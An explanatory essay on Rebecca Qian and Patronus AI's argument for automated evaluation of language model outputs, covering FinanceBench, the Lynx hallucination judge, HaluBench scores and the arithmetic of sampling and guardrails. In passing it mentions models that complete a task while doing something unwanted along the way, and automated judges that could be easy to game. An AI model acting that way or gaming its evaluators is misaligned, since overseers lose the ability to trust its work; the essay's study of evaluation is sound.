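# Rebecca Qian's case for automated evaluation of language model outputs

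## Who Rebecca Qian is and what it means to evaluate a language model

Rebecca Qian, co-founder and chief technology officer of the San Francisco company Patronus AI, argues that people who read samples of a large language model's output cannot keep up with what the model writes once it is deployed. She believes companies need software to check that output, including language models that grade other models' output.

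A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that answers a prompt by generating words, often different ones each time someone enters the same prompt, which makes it hard to test. A programmer can check a calculator by typing in 2 + 2 and looking for 4, but most questions put to an LLM have many acceptable answers and many more bad ones, some of which read very well. Evaluation means finding out how good the answers are. Qian worked on it first as a researcher at Meta and then as a seller of evaluation tools.

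### From Meta to Patronus AI

At FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, Qian studied social bias in language models. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) is based on simple edits, such as changing "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". Human annotators wrote 98,583 such edits, changing the gender, race or age of someone in a passage while preserving the rest of the meaning as far as possible. The researchers used these to train a model that makes the edits automatically, ran it over a large body of text, and trained a language model called FairBERTa on the result. FairBERTa was fairer on most of their measures and no worse at ordinary language tasks.

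They also proposed a measure of fairness that looks a lot like Qian's later work. Their "fairscore" is the share of a classifier's predictions that change when the editing model alters the input. If a classifier sorts 1,000 restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and 30 of its predictions change when "Sue" becomes "Yitong", the fairscore is 3 percent. A lower score is better. The editing model produces the test cases, so nobody has to write them by hand, and a few lines of code count the changes. Qian and her co-authors were wary that their tool could enable "fairwashing", in which a model passes an incomplete test and people then call it safe.

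A few months earlier, Qian had co-written a paper with a different emphasis, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022). It compared five ways of having paid online workers rate chatbots, such as picking the better of two replies at every turn or scoring a single bot after the conversation ended. No method was consistently the best. Qian and her co-authors still treated human ratings as the gold standard and automatic metrics as no replacement for them. They noted that models trained to score other models might do poorly on unfamiliar data, be biased and be easy to game.

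Patronus AI went on to sell models of that sort. The change of position is smaller than it looks, because the 2022 paper dealt with open-ended chat, where raters decided which bot seemed more interesting or more human. Whether an answer agrees with a document is a narrower question, and two careful readers will usually reach the same conclusion. But the worry about bias and gaming also applies to a model that scores only this.

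Qian founded Patronus AI in 2023 with Anand Kannappan, who had worked on explainable machine learning at Meta Reality Labs. Her research had taught her that a model is hard to deploy with confidence if nobody can measure its behaviour. In its launch announcement that September, Patronus AI (2023) said the company grew out of the founders' own trouble evaluating AI outputs, and offered businesses a platform that scored models, generated hostile test questions and compared models with one another. Qian told MongoDB (2024), a database company and partner, that the purpose was to let customers "detect LLM mistakes at scale". In an interview for VentureBeat's *Patronus AI secures $17M to tackle AI hallucinations and copyright violations*, she looked forward to a time when testing a model with Patronus would be as routine as unit-testing code, which means automatically checking each small piece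 of a program.

In 2024 Patronus AI released two models built to grade other models: Lynx, which looks for answers that a source document does not support, and GLIDER, a smaller model that scores text on whatever criteria the user writes. The company's *Products* page divides its history into a phase of evaluating models on static data sets, which ended in 2025, and a phase of improving agents on long tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. Patronus AI now builds simulated environments, which are artificial copies of websites and workplace systems where agents can train and fail without affecting the real ones.

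Investors have funded the change. The company raised $3 million in September 2023, $17 million in May 2024 and $50 million in June 2026, the last in a round led by Greenfield Partners. According to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026), the environments so far mostly cover finance and software engineering. The same report cites Glenn Solomon of Notable Capital as saying that revenue had grown 15-fold in a year and that virtually every major AI lab was a customer. Solomon's firm led the 2024 round, so both claims come from an investor in the company. In *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World’s Intelligence*, the company previewed what it calls a Digital World Model, a language model that predicts how software would respond to an agent's actions.

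A notice from Patronus AI lists its original product, the evaluation platform, as retired, along with Lynx and GLIDER, though the papers on both judges remain public. The notice describes the company as a research lab developing training data and simulated environments for frontier AI. Patronus AI's *Research and engineering under one roof* uses the phrase "behavioral research lab" and highlights a kind of failure that tests rarely catch, in which a model completes the task but does something unwanted along the way. On her website, Qian describes the mission as "scalable oversight", meaning building the infrastructure to understand, measure and align increasingly capable models.

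Qian has a commercial interest in her argument. While she was arguing that manual checking fails, her company, Patronus AI, sold the alternative, and what it sells now is worth more if buyers believe that existing tests are too weak. Much of the evidence for her position also comes from papers by Patronus AI staff. Readers can inspect the papers' methods and numbers, but the company chose what to measure.

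### Two skyscrapers in the wrong city

A test case from HaluBench illustrates the basic vocabulary. HaluBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known labels) that Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues published in *Lynx* (2024), with Qian as last author. They took the case from an older collection called HaluEval. It begins with the facts that 750 Seventh Avenue is a 615-foot office skyscraper in New York City and that 101 Park Avenue is a 629-foot skyscraper in the same city. The question is which city the two buildings are in, and the recorded answer is Albany, New York.

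Cases like this imitate retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system first fetches documents that seem relevant to the user's question, and then an LLM writes an answer from them. Businesses like RAG because a model's training data does not include last week's contracts or the internal holiday policy, and retrieval supplies them without retraining the model. The documents given to the model with the question are called the context. Here the context is the pair of facts about the towers.

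The Albany answer is a hallucination. In general use, the term covers any confident false statement from a model, but Ravi and colleagues define it more precisely as an answer that the context, read in light of the question, does not support. The opposite is a faithful answer.

A person or a program has to catch the bad answer. A program that only compared words would struggle, because the bad answer shares most of its words with the context, including "New York". It might also object to "750 7th Avenue" because the context has "Seventh". A useful checker has to treat "7th" and "Seventh" as the same and Albany and New York City as different, which takes some grasp of language. That is the reason for using a judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge can be a general-purpose model following written instructions or, like Lynx, one trained for the job. In their instructions,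 Ravi and colleagues ask for reasons and a one-word verdict, PASS or FAIL. An answer fails if it contradicts the document or adds information that the document lacks.

This judge scores an answer using only the question, the context and the answer itself, without a known correct answer to compare it with. This is called reference-free evaluation. It matters a great deal to a company with a live product, because customers ask questions that no one has prepared answers for. Testing how good the judge is does require known labels, which HaluBench exists to supply.

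The judge checks whether the answer matches the context, but a user may reasonably want to know whether the answer is true. Some variations on the skyscraper case show that an answer can match the context and be false, or be true without matching the context. Only the second row is the original HaluBench example.

| Context places the towers in | Answer places them in | Supported by the context? | True? | Verdict under the Lynx definition |
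|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | New York City | Yes | Yes | PASS |
| New York City | Albany | No | No | FAIL |
| New York City | Manhattan | No | Yes | FAIL |
| Albany (an error in the document) | Albany | Yes | No | PASS |

The Manhattan answer is correct, but the context never mentions Manhattan, so a strict judge fails it for adding information. The last row is more troubling. If the retrieved document is wrong and the model repeats the mistake, the answer is perfectly faithful, and Qian's hallucination judge would pass it. Ravi and colleagues explicitly count an incorrect answer as faithful if it agrees with the context, even when the context is irrelevant to the question. They reason that a customer's documents may conflict with outside sources, and a judge for RAG has to follow the customer's documents. An airline's chatbot, for example, should quote the airline's own baggage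 rules even if a travel website lists different ones. They leave factual accuracy out of scope and acknowledge that bad retrieval and misinformation in the source documents can still produce wrong answers.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) define hallucination differently in *HalluWorld*. (Gangal works at Patronus AI; Qian is not an author.) They argue that benchmarks define it inconsistently across tasks, and that those for RAG treat the supplied context as the whole truth. They propose that every test should first specify a "reference world", a full record of what is true, and a rule for what to believe when sources conflict. A hallucination is then a claim that is false in that world. In one of their examples, an agent looks for a configuration file on a computer. Suppose an out-of-date log gives the wrong location and the agent repeats it. A Lynx-style judge with the log as its context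 would pass the answer. Liu and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, because their reference is the actual state of the machine. Both verdicts are correct under their own definitions, but a company would be wrong to read "no hallucinations detected" from a Lynx-style judge as "no errors".

### Comparing models, estimating failures, blocking answers

The word "evaluation" is also ambiguous because people use it for at least three different jobs, and a judge can be good enough for one but useless for another. To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose a company's system answers 10,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, a true failure rate of 2 percent. The judge catches 90 percent of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones, so it flags 180 bad answers and 490 good ones, or 670 in all. The 20 bad answers it doesn't flag are missed failures, and the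 490 good answers it flags are false alarms.

One use of an automated judge is comparing models before release. A company choosing between two systems runs both on the same questions and picks the one with fewer flags. If the rival system gets 4 percent of its answers wrong, the same judge would flag 840 of them in total, right and wrong, against 670 for the first system, so the company would still pick the better one. The judge can be fairly inaccurate for this purpose as long as it is equally inaccurate on both systems. But if it caught only 45 percent of the rival's bad answers, perhaps because they were better written, it would flag 660 of the rival's answers, and the company would pick the rival even though it fails twice as often. Qian has grown critical of how the industry makes such comparisons. *How do millions of simulated worlds teach AI to think?*, a podcast summary by Solomon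 and Cahana (2026), reports her discussing evaluations that are too few and cover too little of reality, and a leaderboard culture that rewards the wrong things.

Estimating a failure rate is more demanding, because now the number itself matters. A bank may want to know whether its assistant gets 2 percent of answers wrong or 7 percent before deciding to let customers use it. In the example the judge flags 6.7 percent of answers, more than three times the true rate, and most of the excess comes from false alarms. In general, if *p* is the true failure rate, *c* the share of bad answers the judge catches and *f* the share of good answers it flags, then

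flagged share = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Anyone who knows *c* and *f* can calculate *p* from the flagged share. But finding *c* and *f* requires answers that people have already labelled, drawn from the kind of questions the system actually gets. So people are still needed, even when software evaluates nearly all the answers.

The remaining job is to stop a single bad output before the user sees it. Practitioners often call this kind of check a guardrail. hamel.dev's practical guide *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* distinguishes guardrails from evaluators, which feed dashboards and help developers improve the system but don't block the original answer. Because a guardrail acts on individual answers, good average performance isn't enough. If the judge in the example had been blocking answers, 490 of the 670 it stopped would have been fine. Nearly three in four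 interventions would have annoyed a customer needlessly, and 20 bad answers would still have got through.

Whether it is worse to let a bad answer through or to block a good one depends on the product. hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* gives medical advice as a case where letting a bad answer through may be worse, and creative writing as a case where blocking a good one may be worse. Speed also matters because the user is waiting. For both reasons, the guide recommends fast checks with very few false alarms for live blocking, and almost never a slow LLM judge. One compromise is to run the fast check on every answer and send only the borderline ones to the judge.

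## The argument against checking outputs by hand

Qian gave a short version of her case to CNBC in December 2023, a month after she and her colleagues published a test of language models on financial questions. Her argument has four premises, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

1. Companies mostly test by inspection. Someone types in a few questions, reads the answers and decides whether they look all right. One company told Qian that its method was "vibe checks", and Wiltberger (2025), introducing an evaluation tool from Google, describes much the same habit as "vibe testing". But people can also check outputs carefully. AWS's *How Patronus AI helps enterprises boost their confidence in generative AI*, a promotional article from the company's cloud supplier, describes large firms paying staff and consultants to write test cases and grade the outputs in spreadsheets. That is slow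 and expensive, but it isn't a vibe check.

2. Outputs vary from run to run, so a few good answers prove little. If a model gets a question right 80 percent of the time, three tries in a row will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Developers can turn down the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, though Patronus AI's *LLM Testing* warns that changing one word of the prompt can still change the answer. The objection is that variation calls for more tests, and leaves open whether a person or a program should mark them.

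3. Regulated industries cannot accept even one wrong answer in 20. That depends on what happens to the answer next. An analyst who looks up every figure before using it can live with a worse tool than a customer who acts on the answer directly.

4. Without measurement there is no ground for trust. Kannappan told BigDATAwire's *AI Needs a Third-Party Benchmark. Will It Be Patronus AI?* (2023) that developers were calling their models state of the art "just by cherry picking a few results". This is hard to dispute, but people can measure things too.

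Qian concludes that companies must automate scoring outputs, writing adversarial test cases (questions designed to make a model fail) and monitoring live systems. She told BigDATAwire that evaluation should be continuous and use inputs the model has never seen. Her premises make a good case for testing carefully and often, but they justify automation only if people cannot do enough of that testing by hand, which depends on how much testing is enough.

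### FinanceBench

Her main evidence is *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote. It has 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the United States, and gives each question an answer and the passage that supports it. One asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022, which was $63,078 million. Other questions need a calculation or a judgement, such as whether a business is capital-intensive. The researchers meant the questions to be straightforward, so that doing well on them would be a minimum standard for a model.

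They tried 150 of the questions on four models: GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Varying the documents each model received, and the order of question and document in the prompt, gave 16 configurations and 2,400 answers. In some configurations the model had to rely on a vector store, a database that software searches for passages close in meaning to the question. In others the researchers pasted in the company's filing, cutting it off at roughly 95,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) if it was too long. These are the main results:

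| Model | Documents available | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 14 (9%) | 5 (3%) | 131 (87%) |
| Llama 2 | Search across all filings | 29 (19%) | 104 (70%) | 17 (11%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Search across all filings | 29 (19%) | 20 (13%) | 101 (68%) |
| Llama 2 | Search within the right filing | 62 (41%) | 81 (54%) | 7 (5%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Search within the right filing | 75 (50%) | 17 (11%) | 58 (39%) |
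| Claude 2 | The filing itself | 114 (76%) | 32 (21%) | 4 (3%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | The filing itself | 118 (79%) | 26 (17%) | 6 (4%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Only the pages with the evidence | 128 (85%) | 22 (15%) | 0 (0%) |

(For the row without documents, Islam and colleagues print 126 non-answers, which leaves five questions unaccounted for. Their column total implies 131.)

The most widely repeated figure was 81 percent, the share of questions that GPT-4-Turbo "incorrectly answered or refused to answer" when it had to search all the filings. Patronus AI's partner MongoDB cited it as evidence that models "frequently hallucinated". But GPT-4-Turbo gave no answer in 101 of those 121 failures and a wrong answer in only 20. Fortune (2023) wrote that it "fared only slightly better" than Llama 2 here, since both got 29 right. Yet Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers, more than five times as many. That difference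 matters a great deal to a bank, and Islam and colleagues consider a refusal better than a wrong answer.

The same results show a problem with the one-in-20 standard. Without any documents, GPT-4-Turbo was wrong on only 3 percent of the questions, well within Qian's limit, because it attempted only 19 of them. It got more than a quarter of those wrong. A sensible standard would limit the share of errors among the answers given and require the model to answer most questions. None of the set-ups in the table would have met it. Even when GPT-4-Turbo was given the right pages, 15 percent of its answers were wrong.

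FinanceBench also gives some support to the premise about variation. When the researchers put the question before the filing instead of after it, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate fell from 79 to 25 percent and Claude 2's from 76 to 37 percent. When the prompt contained only the evidence pages, the same change raised GPT-4-Turbo's rate slightly, from 85 to 89 percent. Someone who had tried a few questions with one prompt layout would have had little idea how the models would do with the other.

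XBRL International's *Structured data could unlock AI’s potential in finance* (2024) objected that the figures in the filings already carry machine-readable tags, which the researchers bypassed by using PDFs. XBRL International promotes that tagging standard, but the objection is fair. FinanceBench measured some simple set-ups, and a bank with good engineers could have built a better one. The test set also has defects. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found 9 of the 150 questions unusable because their source documents were broken or missing, and classed 53 of the remaining 141 as requiring retrieval of a single data point.

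All the models in the table date from 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Researchers still use the questions; *Bad Genius* (2026), for example, runs GPT-5.4 on them. But the 150 test cases have been public for three years, so a newer model may have seen the answers in training, which would make a high score hard to interpret. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) tries to avoid this with 537 questions based mainly on documents from 2024 onwards. Its questions are also meant to require several documents, whereas FinanceBench asks about one company at a time.

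The evidence for automated evaluation came from people reading answers. A member of the research team labelled each of the 2,400 responses, and the team discussed the difficult ones and spot-checked samples from every model. People had also done much of the earlier work. Islam and colleagues recruited 20 annotators with a background in finance, and dropped the work of five who left early over quality problems. A senior analyst oversaw the rest, and around 10 to 20 percent of each annotator's cases were checked each week. A program produced 7,983 of the questions by filling templates with figures that two annotators had extracted from the filings.

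This doesn't refute Qian, because a research team can read 2,400 answers once, but a service that gives 100,000 answers a day produces that many in about 35 minutes. Still, careful readers could find the failures and tell wrong answers from refusals, and 150 questions were enough to show that these systems weren't ready. Later researchers have automated part of the grading. *AgenticRAG* (2026) uses a language model to grade answers on FinanceBench, and people then review the results.

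### What a sample of 200 can show

Suppose staff at that service pick 200 of the day's 100,000 answers at random, read them and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 200 good answers is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.5 percent. So the staff can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent, which still allows for nearly 1,500 bad answers a day. Dividing three by the number of answers read gives a quick estimate of this limit, here 3/200.

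Whether checking by hand is good enough depends on the standard. To show that fewer than one answer in 20 is wrong, the staff need only about 60 answers in a row without a failure, which one person might read in an afternoon. The precision depends on how many answers people read, and it hardly changes whether the service gives 100,000 answers a day or ten million. For the standard that Qian named in 2023, checking by hand works quite well for estimating the failure rate.

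Checking by hand stops working when the standard gets much stricter. Kannappan writes on the Patronus AI website that AI agents will need the equivalent of "five nines", a software engineers' term for a system that works 99.999 percent of the time. If that means one failure in 100,000, the staff would have to check about 300,000 answers and find no failures to confirm that a system met the standard, which would take about four years at 200 answers a day. Software could check that many quickly, but if it wrongly flagged even one in 1,000 good answers, the real failures would be hard to find among the false alarms.

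Whatever the standard, reading a random sample is an inexpensive way to estimate a failure rate, but it can't stop the failures that nobody reads. If the true rate is 1.5 percent, the 200 answers will contain about three of the day's 1,500 failures, and the other 1,497 or so will reach users without anyone at the company having read them. To block bad answers before they reach anyone, a company has to check every answer, and at this volume it needs software to do that. I think this is the strongest part of Qian's case, and it doesn't assume that human readers are careless.

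The arithmetic also holds only if the sample is random. Answers that users complained about, or questions a developer happened to think of, don't give the same guarantee. Even a random sample reveals little about rare kinds of question. If 1 percent of users ask about refunds, 200 answers will include about two on refunds. People trying to make a chatbot misbehave choose their questions deliberately, so Qian wants adversarial test cases as well as monitoring.

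### How reliable the readers are

A sample is only useful if its readers recognise failures. If they miss a fifth of the bad answers, finding no failures in 200 answers rules out only failure rates above about 1.9 percent. Some failures are easy to miss. In FinanceBench, Islam and colleagues found wrong answers that included extensive calculations and looked well justified.

Qian's 2022 paper on rating chatbots shows how much human ratings can depend on the procedure. Smith, Qian and colleagues compared a chatbot trained on conversations with a version without that training. When raters chose between the two bots' replies at every turn, they picked the trained bot as more human 81 percent of the time. When other raters compared whole conversations, the figure was 54 percent, little better than chance. Scores for a single bot also depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them,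 perhaps because different workers were online. The pairwise methods took about six hours of paid work for each pair of bots and each quality rated.

Human labels are a much firmer standard for factual questions, such as Boeing's cost of goods sold, than for matters of taste, such as whether text sounds human. But Islam and colleagues accepted some answers that differed from the recorded one, and acknowledged that some of their recorded answers were open to dispute. Automated evaluation has the same problem, because testing an automated judge also requires human labels.

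Patronus AI's *Gamma*, for example, claims that the company's judges saved Gamma, which makes software for generating presentations, more than 1,000 hours of manual evaluation a month. Patronus AI doesn't explain how it counted the hours. A thousand hours a month is roughly the working time of six full-time employees, but it is a saving only if Gamma would otherwise have paid people to do all that reading.

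Gamma had more than 10,000 samples of user feedback, and one common complaint was missing content. Patronus AI set up four judges to look for it, covering such things as whether a presentation left out facts or ignored instructions. To check them, its staff labelled about 30 samples by hand and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

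If a judge and a person agree on 75 percent of cases, and chance alone would give 50 percent, kappa is 0.5. Patronus AI reports "moderate" agreement for the judge of factual completeness, which by a common convention means a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60. That may be good enough for sorting thousands of complaints, but it is far from one error in 20, and 30 samples are too few to estimate kappa precisely. The judge wasn't always wrong when it disagreed with the human labels. In one case it flagged missing content where the labels recorded none, and Patronus AI says the human reader had overlooked the omission in a long text.

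Kannappan told CNBC in 2023 that companies would still need at least a person to guide or review the system's work, although he hoped that much of it could eventually be automated. Patronus AI likewise recommends expert review for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance in its testing guide, which describes manual testing as labour-intensive and inconsistent, but also as a way to catch failures that automation might miss.

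## How an automated judge is built and scored: the Lynx hallucination detector

In 2024, the obvious candidate to judge every answer for a company was a strong general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, with written instructions. Patronus AI (2024) questioned the reliability, scalability and cost of such judges when it announced Lynx that July. Lynx was trained for the job and, Patronus AI said, worked "without the need for manual annotation".

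Ravi and colleagues gave more specific reasons for training a new judge. Outsiders can't inspect closed models like GPT-4o. Models that anyone can download did worse as judges, and the gap widened in specialised fields such as finance and medicine. Even the best closed models missed some hallucinations. In one case, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet both passed an answer that was true but didn't fit the question and the document. The researchers therefore trained an openly available model, Meta's Llama 3, solely to detect hallucinations.

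### Making wrong answers on purpose

Training a judge requires answers labeled good or bad. Good answers were easy to find because researchers had already published collections of questions about documents, with correct answers. To get bad ones, Ravi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the passage, and asked it to change the answer subtly so that it still looked valid but was wrong when checked against the passage. GPT-4o also had to state what it had changed.

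If *q* is the question, *c* the context, *x* the answer and *y* the label (0 or 1), the alteration turns one labelled case into another:

(*q*, *c*, *x*, *y*) → (*q*, *c*, *x̃*, 1 − *y*),

where *x̃* is the altered answer. In Qian's fairness research at Meta, changing "Sue" to "Yitong" was supposed to leave a classifier's verdict alone. Here the edit is supposed to reverse it.

One case uses a report of an American football game in which the Kansas City kicker scored from 42 yards and the Rams' kicker from 41. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". To catch the error, a judge must find both kicks in a long paragraph and compare them. Another case gives PepsiCo's fixed asset turnover, which is revenue divided by the average value of property and equipment, as "3.7%". The percent sign alone makes this answer badly wrong, because on revenue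 of $64.7 billion it would mean PepsiCo owned about $1.75 trillion of property and equipment.

GPT-4o then wrote the reasoning for each label. For an altered answer, the researchers' prompt restated the change and instructed GPT-4o to explain why the answer was unfaithful, without mentioning that the prompt had restated it. For an original answer, the prompt instructed GPT-4o to explain why it was faithful. GPT-4o therefore always had the verdict before explaining it. A model trained on this output could become better than GPT-4o at detection because planting an error is easier than finding one. The drawback is that Lynx was trained on explanations written to fit a known verdict, which may differ from how a careful reader would reach it.

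The last step was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model, in this case Llama 3, on examples of the desired behaviour. Ravi and colleagues used 2,400 examples, 600 from each of four collections: DROP (reading comprehension), CovidQA and PubMedQA (medical research) and RAGTruth (answers from RAG systems). Half the answers were altered. The model learned to return its reasoning as bullet points, followed by PASS or FAIL. The researchers made two versions, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They went through the examples three times in batches of 256, which updated the model only about 28 times, so most of Lynx's abilities came from Llama 3.

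### HaluBench and its scores

To test Lynx, the researchers assembled HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 cases from six sources. HaluEval supplies 10,000 general-knowledge cases, in which ChatGPT wrote the bad answers after being asked to hallucinate. RAGTruth supplies 900 ordinary answers from models, in which people marked the hallucinations. The other four sources, including FinanceBench, supply 1,000 cases each. Half of these cases keep the original answer, and GPT-4o altered the answer in the other half, using the same method as for the training data.

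Expert annotators checked 200 cases, 50 from each of the four altered sources, and agreed with the label 94 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from 90 percent on FinanceBench to 96 percent on CovidQA and PubMedQA. The rates for the four sources work out to 13 disputed cases in total. Ravi and colleagues also had people label all 1,000 FinanceBench cases and used those labels for scoring.

The table below gives accuracy in percent. The "always PASS" column shows the score of a hypothetical judge that passes everything. These scores are based on the counts in Ravi and colleagues' description and, for HaluEval, in *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

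| Task | Origin of the bad answers | Always PASS | Llama 3 70B, untuned | Lynx 8B | Lynx 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 49.9 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 87.9 |
| RAGTruth | Models' own mistakes | 82.2 | 83.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| FinanceBench | GPT-4o alterations | 50.0 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 85.3 |
| DROP | GPT-4o alterations | 50.0 | 69.4 | 77.8 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
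| CovidQA | GPT-4o alterations | 50.0 | 85.0 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o alterations | 50.0 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.1 |
| Mean of the six | | 55.4 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 87.4 | 86.5 |

In the results Ravi and colleagues report, GPT-4o beat Lynx 70B by about four points on both RAGTruth and FinanceBench, although they write that Lynx had the highest accuracy on every task. The overall score is the plain mean of the six task scores, so one RAGTruth case counts as much as 11 HaluEval cases. Weighting every case equally would shrink Lynx's overall lead over GPT-4o from 0.9 points to 0.7.

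The RAGTruth results are the most worrying in the table. Only 160 of the 900 cases are hallucinations, so a judge that passed everything would score 82.2 percent, which is higher than either version of Lynx scored. Lynx was still more useful than such a judge, assuming it caught some of the hallucinations, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many it caught. Untuned Llama 3 70B scored 83.8 percent, so the training lowered accuracy on this task.

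Across the table, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model helped most on the four tasks with errors that GPT-4o introduced deliberately, adding between 8 and 17 points. On the two tasks with errors from other sources, it added 1.4 points on HaluEval and took away 3.6 on RAGTruth. Some of the improvement must be real skill at comparing an answer with a document, because the score rose by almost nine points on FinanceBench, which wasn't among the four training sources. But Lynx may also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's errors, and a deployed system makes errors more like those in RAGTruth.

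Ravi and colleagues report in an appendix that they tried to improve the RAGTruth result by adding 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data. The score on that task rose to 85.8 percent and the mean to 87.8, while scores on most of the other tasks fell slightly. This suggests that the weakness came at least partly from the training data. A company could reduce it by labelling some of its own system's mistakes, but this would bring back some of the manual annotation that Lynx was supposed to make unnecessary.

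Lynx's overall lead of 0.9 points is weak evidence that it is the better judge, because people disputed more than 6 percent of the labels they checked. Label errors may also favor Lynx, which trained on labels produced in the same way and may have learned to reproduce their mistakes. On CovidQA, it agreed with the labels 97.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the human checkers did, though they checked only 50 cases, too few to conclude much from the difference. The paper's table of example hallucinations includes a CovidQA answer that the passage beside it clearly supports. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) left out HaluEval and RAGTruth because of "prevalent annotation errors", so the RAGTruth scores need some caution too.

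HaluEval has a different problem, because a program could get many of its cases in HaluBench right from the answer alone, without reading the document. *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, which Nomic wrote with Patronus AI, mapped the HaluBench answers by similarity of meaning and found that good and bad answers in the HaluEval part formed separate clusters. Nomic, which makes the mapping software, did not see this pattern in the parts that Patronus AI built.

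The comparison also slightly favoured Lynx. Every model received the same prompt, but Lynx had trained on that exact prompt and nobody had tuned it for GPT-4o. The wording and format of a prompt can affect scores a lot. Llama 2 13B, an older model, scored 3.3 percent before fine-tuning, mainly because it didn't return its verdict in the required format, and 77.8 percent afterwards.

The launch publicity led with the most flattering comparison, an 8.3-point lead over GPT-4o on PubMedQA. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI open-sources Lynx, a real-time LLM-based judge of AI hallucinations* then reported that Lynx "dramatically outperformed" GPT-4. It would be fairer to say that a downloadable model had roughly caught up with GPT-4o on this test, which was still useful to a company that wanted to run the judge on its own machines. In their 2026 paper, Liu, Yang and colleagues still used Lynx as one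 of four models that checked the labels on their training data.

### What an 87 percent judge does to 10,000 answers

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong, which is the one-in-20 limit Qian named in 2023. Suppose also that the judge is right 87 percent of the time, whether an answer is correct or wrong.

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 8,265 | 1,235 | 9,500 |
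| Bad answers | 65 | 435 | 500 |
| Total | 8,330 | 1,670 | 10,000 |

Only 26 percent of the flagged answers contain errors, much as in the earlier example, because good answers far outnumber bad ones. But if the company withholds every flagged answer, the error rate among the answers users see falls from 5 percent to 0.8 percent, or about one in 128.

A judge this good could bring any system that is wrong less than about 26 percent of the time under the one-in-20 limit. In one FinanceBench set-up, GPT-4-Turbo had the right pages and still got 15 percent of its answers wrong. If Lynx 70B screened those answers, and its finance score of 81.4 percent applied equally to good and bad ones, 3.9 percent of the answers it passed would be wrong. It would also withhold 28 percent of all answers, and most of the withheld answers would be correct.

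False alarms do less harm if someone can review the flagged answers. Staff who read the 1,670 flagged answers in the main example would find 435 errors, about five times the 84 or so they would find in the same number of answers picked at random. In a live chatbot, there is no time for a person to check, so the system would have to refuse, try again or warn the user.

Proving that a system meets the standard is harder, because calculating the true failure rate from the flagged share (here 16.7 percent) requires accurate error rates for the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 15 percent of good answers on this company's traffic, not the 13 percent the company assumed. The judge would then flag 18.6 percent of all answers, and the company would calculate a failure rate of 7.6 percent for a system whose real rate was still 5 percent. That two-point error in the assumed rate would give the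 wrong result on the one-in-20 test, and Lynx's scores varied by 17 points between tasks.

The result also depends on the assumption that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers. A judge that catches 79 percent of bad answers and passes 95 percent of good ones would also score 87 percent on a test with equal numbers of each. In the example, it would raise only 475 false alarms, and 45 percent of its flags would be real, but it would miss 105 errors instead of 65. A buyer needs both rates, which a single accuracy figure doesn't provide.

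### Lynx 2.0 and GLIDER

Patronus AI later updated the smaller Lynx. According to the company's model card, version 1.1 raised the model's mean score on the six tasks from 82.9 to 84.3 percent. It could process up to 128,000 tokens at once, while the hosted 70-billion-parameter version was limited to 8,000, far too few for a company's full annual report.

Patronus AI trained Lynx 2.0, which also has 8 billion parameters, on long documents from fields such as finance and medicine. The company's *Lynx 2.0 Guide* lists eight kinds of error the model was meant to detect, including wrong calculations, pronouns that refer to the wrong thing and answers that the context only partly supports. Lynx 2.0 averaged 82.6 percent on an expanded set of eight tasks, against 79.2 for version 1.1 and 82.2 for the original Lynx, which has 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many.

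Lynx 2.0's improvement over version 1.1 was uneven across tasks. About four-fifths of the average gain came from SQuAD, a newly added task, where accuracy rose from 76.8 to 98.6 percent. Accuracy on RAGTruth rose from 80.1 to 85.7, which finally put Lynx above the always-PASS score. But Lynx 2.0 did worse than version 1.1 on CovidQA, DROP, PubMedQA and, despite the financial training data, FinanceBench, where it fell from 76.7 to 72.1. On the original six tasks, Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* reports a mean of 84.3 percent, the same as version 1.1 and below GPT-4o's 86.5.

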